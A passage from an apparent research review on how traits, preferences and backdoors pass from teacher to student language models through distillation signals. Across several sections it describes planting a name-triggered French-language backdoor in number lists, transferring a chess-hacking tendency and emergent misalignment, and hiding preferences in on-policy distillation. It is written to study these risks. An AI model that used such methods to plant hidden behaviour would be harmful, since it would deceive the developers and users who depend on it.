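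The evidence that the transfer depended on shared starting weights is also thin. The alignment score was positive but only about 0.06, and when Madl varied the training data, the score did not predict how much transferred. When Madl removed the part of the student's change that lay along the teacher's displacement, 80–88% of the transfer survived. So movement in that direction, which the gradient theorem guarantees, accounts for only a small part of the effect. Repeating the experiment with a student from a different base model would test whether the rest depends on shared starting weights.

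## Transfer from full distributions, single scores and sampled tokens compared

The owl students trained on sampled text and the MNIST students trained on probabilities, so hidden transmission can occur with either kind of target. How much of a trait a student acquires may still depend on how much information its teacher's output contains at each position. The table lists five teacher signals, from densest to sparsest.

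| Signal | What the student receives at each position | When the trait token is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | The teacher's probability for every token | Always |
| Top K | The probabilities of the teacher's K most likely tokens | If it ranks in the top K |
| Single score | The teacher's log-probability for the token the student wrote | If the student writes it |
| Sampled token | One token drawn from the teacher's distribution | If the teacher writes it |
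| Most likely token | The teacher's top choice | If it ranks first |

Training on sampled tokens gives the student the same gradient, on average, as training on the teacher's full distribution, but with added noise. A denser signal should therefore help every route by which traits transfer, including hidden transmission. Measuring how much it helps requires changing the signal while keeping the teacher, the text and the training settings the same, which few experiments do.

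### The function of a random network

The numerical task in *Beyond Owls* comes close to such a test. The teacher had to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. This network takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50, passes them through two hidden layers of 16 units and returns four numbers. Nobody had written about this function, so it could not have appeared in the language model's pretraining data, and no word is related to it in meaning. The teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, needed five passes through 50,000 examples to reach an R² of 0.92. R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average scores 0, and the best linear formula for this network scores 0.27.

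The teacher then extended 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 general instructions. The experimenters filtered digits, number words such as "seven" and sign words such as "minus" out of both this text and the student's target. For the word lists, they further restricted the target to tokens made only of letters, commas and spaces.

Two students trained on this text for 20 passes with the same settings. The one that received the teacher's filtered probabilities reached an R² of 0.38, and the one that received only the sampled tokens reached 0.00. Both gave every answer in the required format of four whole numbers, which the original model had used on 3 of 3,000 inputs. The sampled text therefore seems to have passed on the format but none of the function. Some of the format may have come from the text itself, since most of it was bare comma-separated lists. Training a student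 on word lists from an untuned teacher would show how much.

The experimenters rescaled the teacher's remaining probabilities to sum to one, but they don't describe restricting the student's softmax in the same way. If the student's softmax covered the whole vocabulary, every digit had a target probability of zero, and training slightly lowered the probabilities the student gave to digits. Either way, the student had no raised digit probabilities to copy. Related words can't explain the result either. They might make numbers more likely in general, but the student couldn't learn from them which four numbers go with which inputs.

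The 0.38 comes from the most successful of three random networks. For the other two, students trained on probabilities reached 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below what a linear formula achieves. Those students had clearly learned something about the function, but only the best result suggests that a student learned much of its nonlinear part.

Sampled text may still be able to transmit the function despite the 0.00 result. The student saw the same samples 20 times, and this repetition does not average out their sampling noise, which the teacher's full distributions don't have. The two students also shared a learning rate, which may not suit both kinds of target.

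The successful student learned something broader than a steering vector could reproduce. The experimenters trained a vector directly on examples of the task and added it at one layer of the original model, where it achieved an R² of 0.39. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. With the inputs written out as English words, the vector scored −0.13 and the student 0.16. Blank and colleagues' account, in which a student learns a single steering vector, may therefore be incomplete for skills of this kind.

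### A backdoor in lists of numbers

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. *Beyond Owls* fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. On average, these teachers answered in French for 95.5% of prompts containing female names from their training, and for none of the prompts with male names or no names.

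Each teacher then continued 200,000 short lists of numbers. The experimenters removed the answers that the untuned model would also have given. They kept the half of the remaining answers whose probability had risen most through the teacher's fine-tuning, which left about 90,000 rows.

The mask was stricter than in the random-network task. At each position, the experimenters took the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, kept only those in a set of 29 tokens that occur in valid number lists, and compared the teacher's distribution over the remaining tokens with the student's. Because both softmaxes cover only these tokens, the loss does not directly raise or lower the probability of any name or French word.

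After 16 passes, the three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with the female names from the teacher's training, and on none of the prompts with male names or no names. Their individual rates were 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%. With female names that the teacher had not trained on, the average was 20.2%. Neither the text nor the target contained anything related to names or French, so this is hidden transmission through probabilities.

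Sampled tokens also transmitted the backdoor, but less efficiently. One student trained on 4.5 million rows of sampled numbers, 50 times as many as the others had. It gave its first French answer after about 3.4 million training examples, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

The factor of 50 overstates the difference in training, because the students trained on probabilities went through their 90,000 rows 16 times, or about 1.4 million examples in all. The students also differed in more than the training signal. The sampled-text student learned from a teacher that had a steering vector instead of fine-tuned weights, and it trained a rank-1 adapter on all layers, while the others trained rank-8 adapters on the attention layers alone. The choice of adapter had a large effect. When teacher and student both used rank-8 adapters on all layers, French answers never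 exceeded 1.0%, but they reached 3.5% with rank-1 adapters on all layers. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap is due to the signal.

The random-network result is cleaner and supports the same conclusion. The student that received probabilities learned far more than the student that received samples, even though the mask had removed every token that could express the skill. Better transfer through full distributions than through sampled text is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the student copied the trait's own tokens. Removing those tokens from the target, as Tang and colleagues did with the names of bears and other animals, tests for copying directly.

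A tendency to cheat also transferred under the mask of 29 number tokens. The experimenters steered Qwen3.6-27B to hack a chess program that it could not beat fairly, then trained students on its token probabilities for 100,000 of its number lists. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers. Each student played only 64 games. No student trained on sampled tokens, so the experiment does not measure how much more the probabilities transferred than samples would have.

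### Letter counting from sampled text alone

Some skills transfer through sampled text without millions of examples. For another task in *Beyond Owls*, the experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count how often a given letter occurs in a string of about a dozen words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. This teacher then answered 11,000 general instructions, and the experimenters filtered out prompts and answers containing words related to counting letters or spelling.

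A student trained on the text of these answers reached 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, stayed at 26.6%. When the experimenters limited both the teacher's and the student's adapters to the attention layers, the student reached 59.8%.

Copying the teacher's way of answering is unlikely to explain the student's gain. The best of six written instructions for careful counting raised the original model's score only to 29.8%. A student based on a different model, Nemotron-3-Nano, gained nothing from Qwen's answers, although it learned to count letters well when trained on the task itself. This result fits a signal that depends on shared starting weights better than it fits a hint in the text that any capable model could use.

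Qwen could already count letters, though badly, so the teacher's text only had to strengthen an existing ability, whereas the random network's function was entirely new to the student. That may be why samples were enough to teach letter counting but not the random function, but the two experiments also used different amounts of text, learning rates and filters. The letter-counting experiment didn't train a student on the teacher's probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a denser signal would help there too.

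Sampled text may work best when the same small shift occurs at many positions, because the student can then average over them. Tang and colleagues tested an extreme case with lists of numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's continuations, then took continuations from the untuned model and replaced every number with a random draw from these frequencies. The numbers in the new lists didn't depend on the prompt or on earlier numbers, yet the lists produced 40–92% of the transfer that the teacher's own lists did in three Pythia-160M variants, and 5–36% in four OLMo models of about a billion parameters. In Pythia at least, the frequencies of the numbers are therefore enough to transmit much of the preference, and a student can learn those frequencies from a large enough sample. A function that ties particular outputs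 to particular inputs may leave a more complicated trace, with less repetition to average over, though nobody has shown that this is why sampled text failed to transmit the random network.

### Full distributions over the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the teacher writes no text, and the student learns only from the teacher's scores. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy students, which received the teacher's full distributions, acquired a strong preference in fewer training steps than students trained on the teacher's sampled numbers. Training the on-policy students on a few hundred distinct text samples, each used many times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. A signal without sampling noise should allow this, because a repeated text still supplies an exact target at every position.

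However, the gain in speed has several possible causes. One group of students trained on their own continuations of ordinary documents, and the other on the teacher's number lists. The on-policy target also included the probabilities of animal names, which later turned out to account for much of the transfer at K = 10. The teachers also differed in the main on-policy experiments, where they had learned their preference from synthetic documents rather than favourite-animal prompts.

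In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to plant hidden preferences in a model, then tried to expose them. Their base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the teacher was the same model instructed to name owls as its favourite animal or Fanta as its favourite soda. The student continued sequences of digits, and training moved its distribution at each position towards the teacher's. The loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two and weights the two comparisons equally.

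The preference appeared quickly. Talaei and colleagues chose checkpoints for their tests after 24 training steps for owls and 36 for Fanta, or about 1,500 and 2,300 prompts at 64 prompts per step. They had first tried off-policy distillation on a fixed set of the teacher's outputs and found the on-policy version "substantially more sample-efficient", but give no figures for the difference.

The digit sequences contain nothing about owls or soft drinks, and Talaei and colleagues conclude that the preference must come from the teacher's distributions. The student could still have learned it by overt imitation. The paper describes no masking, so the target could include a raised probability for "owl" or "Fanta" at every position, which the student could copy. In another version, the instruction described owls without using the word, and the student still named owls in answer to 94% of questions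 about favourite animals. This version does not rule out overt imitation either, because the description may lead the teacher to favour owls and so raise the probability of "owl".

Talaei and colleagues trained all of these students' weights. But Blank and colleagues had found no transfer of a prompted preference when they trained all the weights of larger chat models on sampled numbers. The denser signal, the on-policy text and copying of "owl" could each explain the difference. Repeating Talaei and colleagues' experiment with the softmax restricted to number tokens would show whether copying was necessary for the transfer.

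### One score for each token

On-policy distillation can work with far less than a full distribution. In a common version, the student writes a token y and the teacher returns only its own log-probability for that token. The training signal is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

a(y) = log p_S(y) − log p_T(y)

If each score affects only the token it belongs to, the gradient for the student's logit of token v is:

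a(y) · (1[v = y] − p_S(v))

Averaged over the tokens the student might write, this equals p_S(v) · [a(v) − D], where D is the reverse KL divergence. That is exactly the gradient of the reverse divergence over the full vocabulary. Single scores therefore give the same gradient on average as on-policy full distributions, but with added noise. Sampled text has the same relationship to off-policy full distributions.

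Filtering the text affects single scores more than full distributions. In the earlier three-token example, the full reverse divergence gives the logit of "owl" a gradient of about −0.0034, with or without the filter. If an experimenter discards every text in which the student writes "owl", single scores give an average gradient of about −0.00003, roughly a hundred times smaller. Training still pushes the logit up slightly because the teacher's scores for "7" and "12" come from a softmax that includes "owl".

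In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared single scores with sampled text and full distributions. They made teachers by fine-tuning chat models on one narrow kind of harmful response, such as bad medical advice. This tends to make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The students started from the original, well-behaved models and trained on harmless prompts about many topics. Some learned from text the teacher had written, some from the teacher's full distributions over that text, and some from the teacher's single scores for text the students had written themselves.

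This is the most even comparison of the three signals. All three used the same teacher, prompts, batch size and number of training steps, and the experimenters chose the best learning rate for each. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and give the percentage of test answers that were harmful but coherent, averaged over four teachers. MATH is a collection of mathematics problems.

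| | Broad prompts | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Single scores, on-policy | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Full distributions | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The teachers gave such answers 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%. On broad prompts, single scores did nearly as well as full distributions and clearly better than sampled text, but on MATH they lost their lead over sampled text. Small differences in the MATH column deserve little weight, because Askin and colleagues elsewhere report 28.0% for what appears to be the same test of full distributions.

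Single scores worked better than sampled text on broad prompts, even though both come from noisy draws. Askin and colleagues suggest that the teacher's guidance is more useful on text the student is likely to write. Another possible explanation is that the student's writing changes as it learns, which gives the teacher new tokens to score, while teacher-written text stays fixed.

The students might have begun by writing an occasional harmful answer, which the teacher then scored highly. To check this, the experimenters had Gemini remove misaligned answers from the students' writing before each update. The filter discarded 15–20% of the text, but after three passes the students were as misaligned as those trained without it. The transfer therefore didn't require reinforcing openly harmful answers.

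Much of this transfer may be closer to imitation than to hidden transmission. The broad prompts ask for advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries, the tasks on which the teachers had learned to behave badly. A teacher that favours reckless advice can give a high score to a dismissive phrase even in an answer that passes the filter overall. Mathematics leaves less room for this, and transfer there was much lower, although each pass contained six times as many examples. But if overt imitation explained the advantage of full distributions over sampled text, that advantage should be proportionally smaller on MATH. Measured as a rise above the original model's 6.7%, full distributions produced about 1.3 times as much transfer as samples on broad prompts and between 1.1 and 1.3 times as much on MATH, depending on which MATH figure is right. These ratios are too close to show that imitation explains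 the advantage.

Full distributions also let the experimenters separate the effect of the teacher's probabilities from the effect of who wrote the text. When the students trained on the reference solutions to the MATH problems, which the teacher had not written, their rate was still 21.8%. In a test with Qwen3-14B, one model had learned to give harmful medical tutoring and another to write harmful summaries of sports texts. The medical model wrote the answers that two students trained on. The student trained on the medical model's distributions over these answers gave harmful answers to 65.2% of medical tutoring questions, compared with only 5.0% for the student trained on the sports model's distributions. The traits the students acquired therefore depended mainly on whose probabilities they matched, and much less on who had written the text.

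### The teacher's most likely token

A student trained only on the teacher's top choice can acquire a trait nearly as well as one trained on the full distribution, even though it gets no information about the other tokens. Madl repeated the masked-token experiment, in which the student trains on random tokens with a word such as "seven" left out of the loss. The masked word's probability, averaged over six words, reached 0.55 when the target was the teacher's whole remaining distribution and 0.51 when it was only the teacher's most likely remaining token.

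The teacher's bias in this experiment is strong enough to show in its top choice alone. With "seven" masked, the teacher probably ranks another number word first. Orthogonalising the row of "seven" against its neighbours again removed the effect, so the bias passed through related tokens, as before.

A weaker bias can leave the top choice unchanged. In the three-token example, the teacher and student both rank "7" first, so the teacher's liking for owls changes the probabilities but not the top choice. Samples are noisy, but enough of them would show the difference. The top choice has no sampling noise, but it shows a shift only when the shift changes which token ranks first. The target then exaggerates the shift, because it gives the leading token a probability of 1 however narrowly it leads.

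Such changes of rank are apparently common enough in lists of numbers. Madl notes that the preferences studied in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* also transferred when the teacher always wrote its most likely token. In Madl's own test with number sequences and a masked favourite digit, students of a Pythia teacher acquired the preference equally well from its most likely tokens and from sampled sequences. With Qwen3.5-0.8B, the digit's probability reached 0.018 with the most likely tokens and 0.011 with the sampled sequences.

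## Students trained from scratch on a larger sibling's probabilities

Most of the language-model students described so far were already pretrained when distillation began, and many were copies of the teacher's base model. Developers also use full-distribution distillation to pretrain small models from random weights. These students do not share their teacher's starting weights, so they must acquire any traits through a mechanism that does not require them to.

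### How developers train small models this way

Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes three open models. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, learned by ordinary next-token prediction. The 2-billion and 9-billion models learned from a larger teacher's token probabilities over their pretraining text. In one of the report's trials, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks when trained on 500 billion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, and 60.3 when trained without one.

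Google distilled every size of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, using only part of each teacher distribution. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers sampled 256 tokens per position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, set the target for all other tokens to zero, and rescaled the sampled tokens' probabilities to sum to one. If the draws are independent, a token with a probability of 0.03 is almost always sampled, while one with a probability of 0.001 is sampled at about 23% of positions. If the sampled tokens also hold most of the teacher's probability, the rarer token's average target is roughly a quarter of the teacher's probability for it. The student would therefore pick up the teacher's strong preferences almost in full but its faint ones much more weakly.

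Teacher and student must share at least part of their vocabulary for their distributions to be compared token by token. When Tang and colleagues distilled between Pythia and AMD-OLMo-1B, for example, they kept only the first 50,277 vocabulary entries, on which the two tokenizers agree. Siblings usually share a vocabulary, an architecture and much of their training data. But they differ in width and often in depth, so their weight matrices have different shapes and they cannot start from the same weights.

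Some small siblings start with weights from a larger trained model instead of random weights. Meta made the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (cutting out parts of the network) and then training what was left using token probabilities from the 8B and 70B models. If the larger model already had a trait, the student may inherit it with those weights before distillation begins.

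### Routes that do not need shared weights

Overt imitation works for any student that trains on the trait token's probability. A student with random weights gives each token in Pythia's vocabulary a probability of around 1/50,304, or 0.00002. If the teacher gives "owl" a probability of 0.03 at some position, the gradient on the student's logit for "owl" starts at about −0.03, whatever random weights the student has.

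A pretraining corpus also contains sentences about favourite animals. The owl experiment kept such text away from the student, but in general pretraining the teacher assigns token probabilities to it too. A teacher with a preference for owls will then give "owl" a higher probability where a sentence names a favourite animal. Unless the developer filters out those documents, the student can learn the preference from these probabilities without any hidden signal.

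Related tokens could also pass on a trait without shared starting weights, as Madl found with a student from a different pretraining run, whose output matrix probably had similar neighbours for the masked word. Distillation from scratch should bring the two output matrices closer still. To see why, measure every logit from its average over the vocabulary, which removes the constant that the softmax ignores, and suppose that the student matches its teacher after every text x. Then, for every token v:

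w_S(v) · h_S(x) = w_T(v) · h_T(x)

Here w is a token's row in the output matrix, h is the hidden state, and S and T stand for student and teacher. If the teacher's row for "seven" lies halfway between its rows for "six" and "eight", its logit for "seven" is always the average of the other two. The same must then be true of the student's logits, even though its rows have a different length and began as random numbers. A narrower student cannot match its teacher exactly, so it would reproduce such relations only approximately.

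Masking works differently in a student that starts from scratch. In Madl's experiments, the student already had a trained row for the masked word, and the hidden state moved towards it. If a developer masks "owl" throughout pretraining, and the model has separate matrices for input and output, the output row for "owl" gets no gradient and stays random. Tang and colleagues saw something similar on the input side of Pythia-160M, in rows that belong to no token in the data. After 143,000 steps, those rows had become shorter but kept their original directions. The related-token route therefore works only if the student learns the masked word somewhere, for instance from documents where the mask does not apply. In models that use one matrix for both input and output, the word only has to occur in the text.

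Madl's alignment score does not detect this route, and Madl warns that a low score can look reassuring while a trait still passes through. The score is not defined for siblings of different widths.

The gradient theorem does not apply to students trained from scratch on a larger sibling's probabilities, and the small MNIST students that started with different random weights from their teacher learned none of its digits. Hidden transmission is still possible, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, students of a different size from their teacher recovered some of its memorised items without training on them, because enough outputs narrow down the function that produced them.

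### Sampled numbers between separately pretrained models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5, but these models differ in almost everything. Tang and colleagues therefore used families of small models that differ in fewer ways. The PolyPythia models are versions of Pythia-160M pretrained with different random starting weights, a different order of the training data, or both. The DataDecide OLMo models, with about a billion parameters, also differ in their training corpus.

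PolyPythia's developers had intended three of the released models to have their own starting weights, but by the first training step all three had exactly the weights of the original Pythia-160M. Tang and colleagues therefore pretrained new versions. They also retrained Pythia-160M with the same starting weights, data and order, but on fewer processors. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained on the data in different orders. Tiny numerical differences probably accumulated over pretraining. Two models that start from the same random weights can therefore diverge widely, whereas the teacher and student in the owl experiment were both copies of one finished model.

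For each pair of models, the experimenters usually fine-tuned ten teachers to prefer a given animal. They trained students on 10,000 of each teacher's number lists, using 30 to 56 combinations of settings. For each combination, they also trained a control on numbers from the untuned base model. The table shows the share of students whose probability for the animal exceeded that of every control for the pair, and the median gain among those students.

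| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

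The medians include only students that beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models was smaller still. But it occurred too often to be chance. Of the 26,879 students that shared neither starting weights nor data order with their teacher, 5,010 beat every control. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the labels of students and controls 20,000 times, the count was 586 or lower in 95% of the shuffles.

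The median gain among successful students also differed between animals, which the pooled median of 0.8 points does not show. For dogs it was 5.6 points, and one student gained 61.1. For cats, lions and pigs the median was between 0.4 and 0.9 points.

In Pythia, sharing the random starting weights clearly helped, even when the two models had read the data in different orders. In OLMo it did not help. The median gain was 9.6 points when teacher and student came from the same model, 2.1 when their models had the same starting weights but different corpora, and 2.5 when their models differed in both. The most important factor seems to be that teacher and student come from the same finished model, which is never the case for a student trained from scratch.

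The pair most like a sibling pipeline is a Pythia-410M teacher with a Pythia-160M student. When the two were pretrained on data in the same order, 31% of students beat every control, compared with 11% when the order differed. Average transfer across all students was 1.2 points higher with a shared order, but this is weak evidence (p = 0.048), and data order made no significant difference when the smaller model taught the larger one. Still, siblings trained on the same data stream may be slightly more susceptible to each other's traits.

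These results conflict less with the earlier failure than they may seem to. Cloud and colleagues counted how often a student named the animal, and a gain of a point or two would be hard to see that way. Some of the larger gains also took unusually long training. Transfer between different Pythia models was still rising after 20 passes through the number lists, while transfer within the same model usually peaked after 3 to 10. By then, many of the strongest cross-model students had become noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, which a developer would be unlikely to accept.

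Blank and colleagues say that subliminal learning does not transfer between models, based on the steering test described earlier. Steering OLMo-3-7B with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number lists and had no effect on how well it predicted Qwen's ordinary text. But two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and one to reason at length, did get better at predicting each other. This supports the idea that the signal in the numbers is mostly specific to one model or its close relatives. The test did not train a student on another model's output, however, so it does not contradict the small effects in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

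### Full distributions between separately pretrained models

With full distributions, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a student built from the same model as its teacher. They tested all 100 teacher-student pairs of ten Pythia-160M versions for bears and lions, and a smaller set of pairs for four more animals. The students trained as in the earlier bear experiment, with reverse KL. Every student assigned a higher probability to its teacher's animal than its control did.

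They then tried models of different sizes and families. Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters taught one another a preference for bears, and Pythia-6.9B taught smaller ones. AMD-OLMo-1B and each of two Pythia models taught each other, as did Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B. The preference transferred in 26 of the 30 pairs of different models, counting a pair only if the average gain was at least 0.02 and its 95% confidence interval lay above zero. In 13 of the 30, the student gained more from the different model than from a teacher built from its own base model. That difference was about 0.3 when AMD-OLMo-1B taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B. Stronger preferences in the teachers can't explain all 13 cases, because in 5 of them the teacher built from a different model had the weaker preference.

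These models therefore transmitted traits to each other easily through full distributions, though they had transmitted hardly any through numbers. The obvious reason is overt imitation. The target included the probability of "bear", which means the same thing in every model, while a shift in the frequencies of numbers may be meaningful only in a model with similar weights. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of experiment also used different text and different teachers.

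When Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M in the masking test, almost none of the transfer remained without the animal names, so the related-token route contributed little there either. It might contribute more with a teacher as strongly biased as Madl's, which favoured its trait token even after random text. The test also used a smaller model to teach a larger one, the reverse of what developers do.

All four failures among the 30 pairs involved a large teacher and a small student. Pythia-160M acquired almost nothing from teachers with a billion parameters or more, and only a little from Pythia-410M, although it passed its preference to every Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters. Two other results count against a general rule that small students are fairly safe from larger siblings. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B differ in size by about the same ratio as Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but transfer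 between them was not clearly stronger in either direction. And under forward KL, transfer between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M was almost equal in both directions, except when the loss kept only ten tokens. The weak transfer to the small student may therefore come from reverse KL, which pushes only weakly on tokens to which the student gives low probability. Pretraining on teacher probabilities normally minimises cross-entropy, which amounts to forward KL.

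### Students early in pretraining

Every student in those experiments was a pretrained model with a small adapter. To find out when a model becomes able to acquire a preference, Tang and colleagues also distilled between checkpoints of Pythia-160M variants, from step 1,000 of pretraining to the final step, 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

In all 33 combinations of models compared, students saved after 2,000 training steps, or about 4 billion tokens, acquired almost nothing from teachers at later stages. A teacher at 2,000 steps did pass its preference to later students, even though that preference was weaker, so the early students' failure was not because a preference is hard to pass on at that stage. Students became receptive between 2,000 and 4,000 steps, whether or not they shared starting weights, data order or corpus with their teacher.

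One possible reason is that a model at 2,000 steps has not yet learned that a sentence about a favourite animal should end with an animal. It also writes poor text, which may make the teacher's scores less useful. The result suggests when a from-scratch student might start to acquire a preference, but not that it would never acquire one. The distillation runs here lasted 625 steps, whereas a student pretrained on a sibling's probabilities keeps receiving them long after it becomes able to acquire a preference.

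Learning from sampled numbers required a student much further into training. Even at 85,000 steps, the Pythia-160M checkpoint acquired little from any teacher's numbers, although its own numbers worked well on later checkpoints. A student trained from scratch might therefore be able to imitate its teacher overtly long before it could respond to a hidden signal, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that order.

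### A suppressed skill and a student with random weights

Machine unlearning tries to remove a skill from a trained model. The usual methods fine-tune the model until its outputs no longer show the skill, but a little training on the same subject quickly brings it back, which suggests that the weights still hold much of it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained students from random weights on the full distributions of a teacher that had been through this kind of unlearning, to see whether the students would also retain the skill without showing it.

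In one setting, the researchers pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. In another, the model learned arithmetic, and they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For comparison, they trained models that never saw the unwanted material.

Lee and colleagues began with an ideal case, using a teacher that had never been trained on the unwanted subject. One student was the original model, fine-tuned to match the teacher's distributions on both wanted and unwanted text. The other started from random weights and trained on the same targets. Both came to match the teacher almost perfectly. The researchers then trained all three models on the unwanted subject for 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded each model's fastest recovery. The student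 built from the original model relearned the skill quickly. The student that started from random weights took about as long as the teacher, which was learning the subject for the first time. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs while one still has a skill in its weights that the other never had.

The next teachers were models that had learned the skill and then unlearned it by one of three methods. One method raises the model's error on the unwanted text, another flattens its predictions on that text, and the third, called RMU, pushes its internal activations in a random direction. Students with the same architecture but randomly initialized weights learned to match these teachers' distributions under forward KL. The students relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted material.

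The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for a teacher whose predictions had been flattened. The RMU teacher's outputs therefore still showed some of the skill, and a student could have learned that part by overt imitation.

The distillation text included Korean and multiplication, so the students were also trained on their teachers' poor predictions for both. They copied the suppression but mostly did not acquire the knowledge of Korean that remained in the teacher's weights and let it relearn the language so quickly.

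A trait can transfer even when the teacher does not show it on the training text. A student that matched its teacher on every possible input would be bad at Korean if the teacher had unlearned Korean. It would also love owls if the teacher did, even if it was trained only on number lists. Better imitation therefore removes the skill but transmits the preference. Lee and colleagues' result concerns knowledge that the teacher's outputs do not show even on the subject itself. A preference for owls, or a backdoor with a rare trigger, does show in the teacher's outputs, but not on the text the student receives.

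The French-speaking backdoor in *Beyond Owls* passed to students through the probabilities of number tokens alone, but those students were copies of the teacher's base model. A student with random weights would have to learn the behaviour from the same numbers without the connections that the copies already had. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that such a student recovers little of a teacher's internal knowledge by default, although their targets trained the students not to have the skill in question.

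The study also offers a comparison for pruned students. In a cheaper version of the method, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model and then repair it by distillation from its undamaged self. The student's starting weights are:

θ = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the unlearned model is lost. At α = 0 the student is an exact copy, and when α and β are both 1 it starts from random weights. A student that keeps more of the original weights needs less training to recover the wanted skills, but it also relearns the unwanted one more easily. At its strongest setting, the method made relearning as slow as in a model trained without the unwanted material, using 60–80% as much computation. Pruning damages a model differently, but a pruned copy may also retain skills or traits that its teacher's probabilities no longer show.

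None of these studies tests hidden transmission from a larger sibling to a student trained from scratch. Such a test would train a language model from random weights on the probabilities of a larger teacher that has a preference, with the preference's tokens and related tokens left out of the target. Tang and colleagues used biased teachers, but their students were already pretrained. Lee and colleagues' students started from random weights but were the same size as their teachers, which had been trained to hide a skill. Sampled numbers transfer traits only weakly between separately pretrained models, but this is only indirect evidence that hidden transmission to a from-scratch student would be small.

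## Tests that tell the routes apart, and what should count as subliminal

Suppose a student trained from scratch acquired a preference from a larger teacher in the same model family, even though the experimenters had removed the tokens for that preference and related ones from the target probabilities. Whether that would be subliminal learning depends on the definition, and researchers already use the term for quite different results.

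### Four criteria in use

Cloud and colleagues defined subliminal learning as learning traits from model-generated data that is "semantically unrelated to those traits". When a student is trained on its teacher's full token probabilities, applying this definition requires deciding whether "data" includes those probabilities. Their language-model experiments did not require that decision, because the text was also the training target.

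The text criterion is the loosest, since it requires only that the trait be absent from the text. Talaei and colleagues apply it when they describe a bias that transfers "without any biased content appearing in the training text". Tang and colleagues also use the term "subliminal" for students trained on the probability of "bear", although they report separately what happened when they removed that probability.

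Under the target criterion, the trait must also be absent from the training target. Madl calls the set-up that leaves the trait token out of the loss "a genuine subliminal channel" and treats the unmasked version as a positive control. Madl acknowledges that the mask leaves words related to the trait in the target. By contrast, *Beyond Owls* filtered digits and task-related words out of both the text and the target in the random-network task.

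Some definitions of subliminal learning include the condition that the student and teacher share starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes the student as "an initially identical model" to the teacher. Cloud and colleagues instead reported as a finding that the two models need a common base model, and Tang and colleagues treated this as a question to test.

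Hadley and Gultepe also distinguish semantic from non-semantic changes in a teacher's output. A teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. That change would be semantic because it comes from an association in the training data. A non-semantic change comes from accidental connections in one model's weights. Another model should have learned many of the same associations, but not the same accidental connections. This suggests a reader criterion, under which a trait counts as subliminal only if an unrelated model reading the training targets cannot infer it.

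### Searching and masking

Even if a search finds no mention of a trait in a text, the text may still be related to the trait. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, instructed Olmo 3 7B to love owls and had it answer everyday moral dilemmas. A word filter removed every answer that mentioned animals or nature, 48% of the total, and a language model then rejected any that seemed unlike an ordinary assistant's. The remaining answers still used the first person 56% of the time, compared with 4% for the same model without the instruction. A word filter would miss this difference because its list of forbidden words would not include "I".

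Searching the text also doesn't reveal the teacher's probabilities. Masking the trait tokens directly tests whether the student needs them to acquire the trait. If the trait still transfers, something else was enough, possibly a related word.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret because the effects of the two routes need not add up. Suppose that overt imitation or hidden transmission alone would raise the probability of "bear" to 0.30, and that both together would raise it to 0.35 (invented figures). Masking "bear" would then lower the probability only from 0.35 to 0.30, which makes overt imitation look unimportant even though it could have produced most of the effect by itself. The reverse experiment would train the student on the teacher's logits for the trait tokens and the base model's logits for all other tokens. Running both experiments would show whether either route is sufficient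 on its own.

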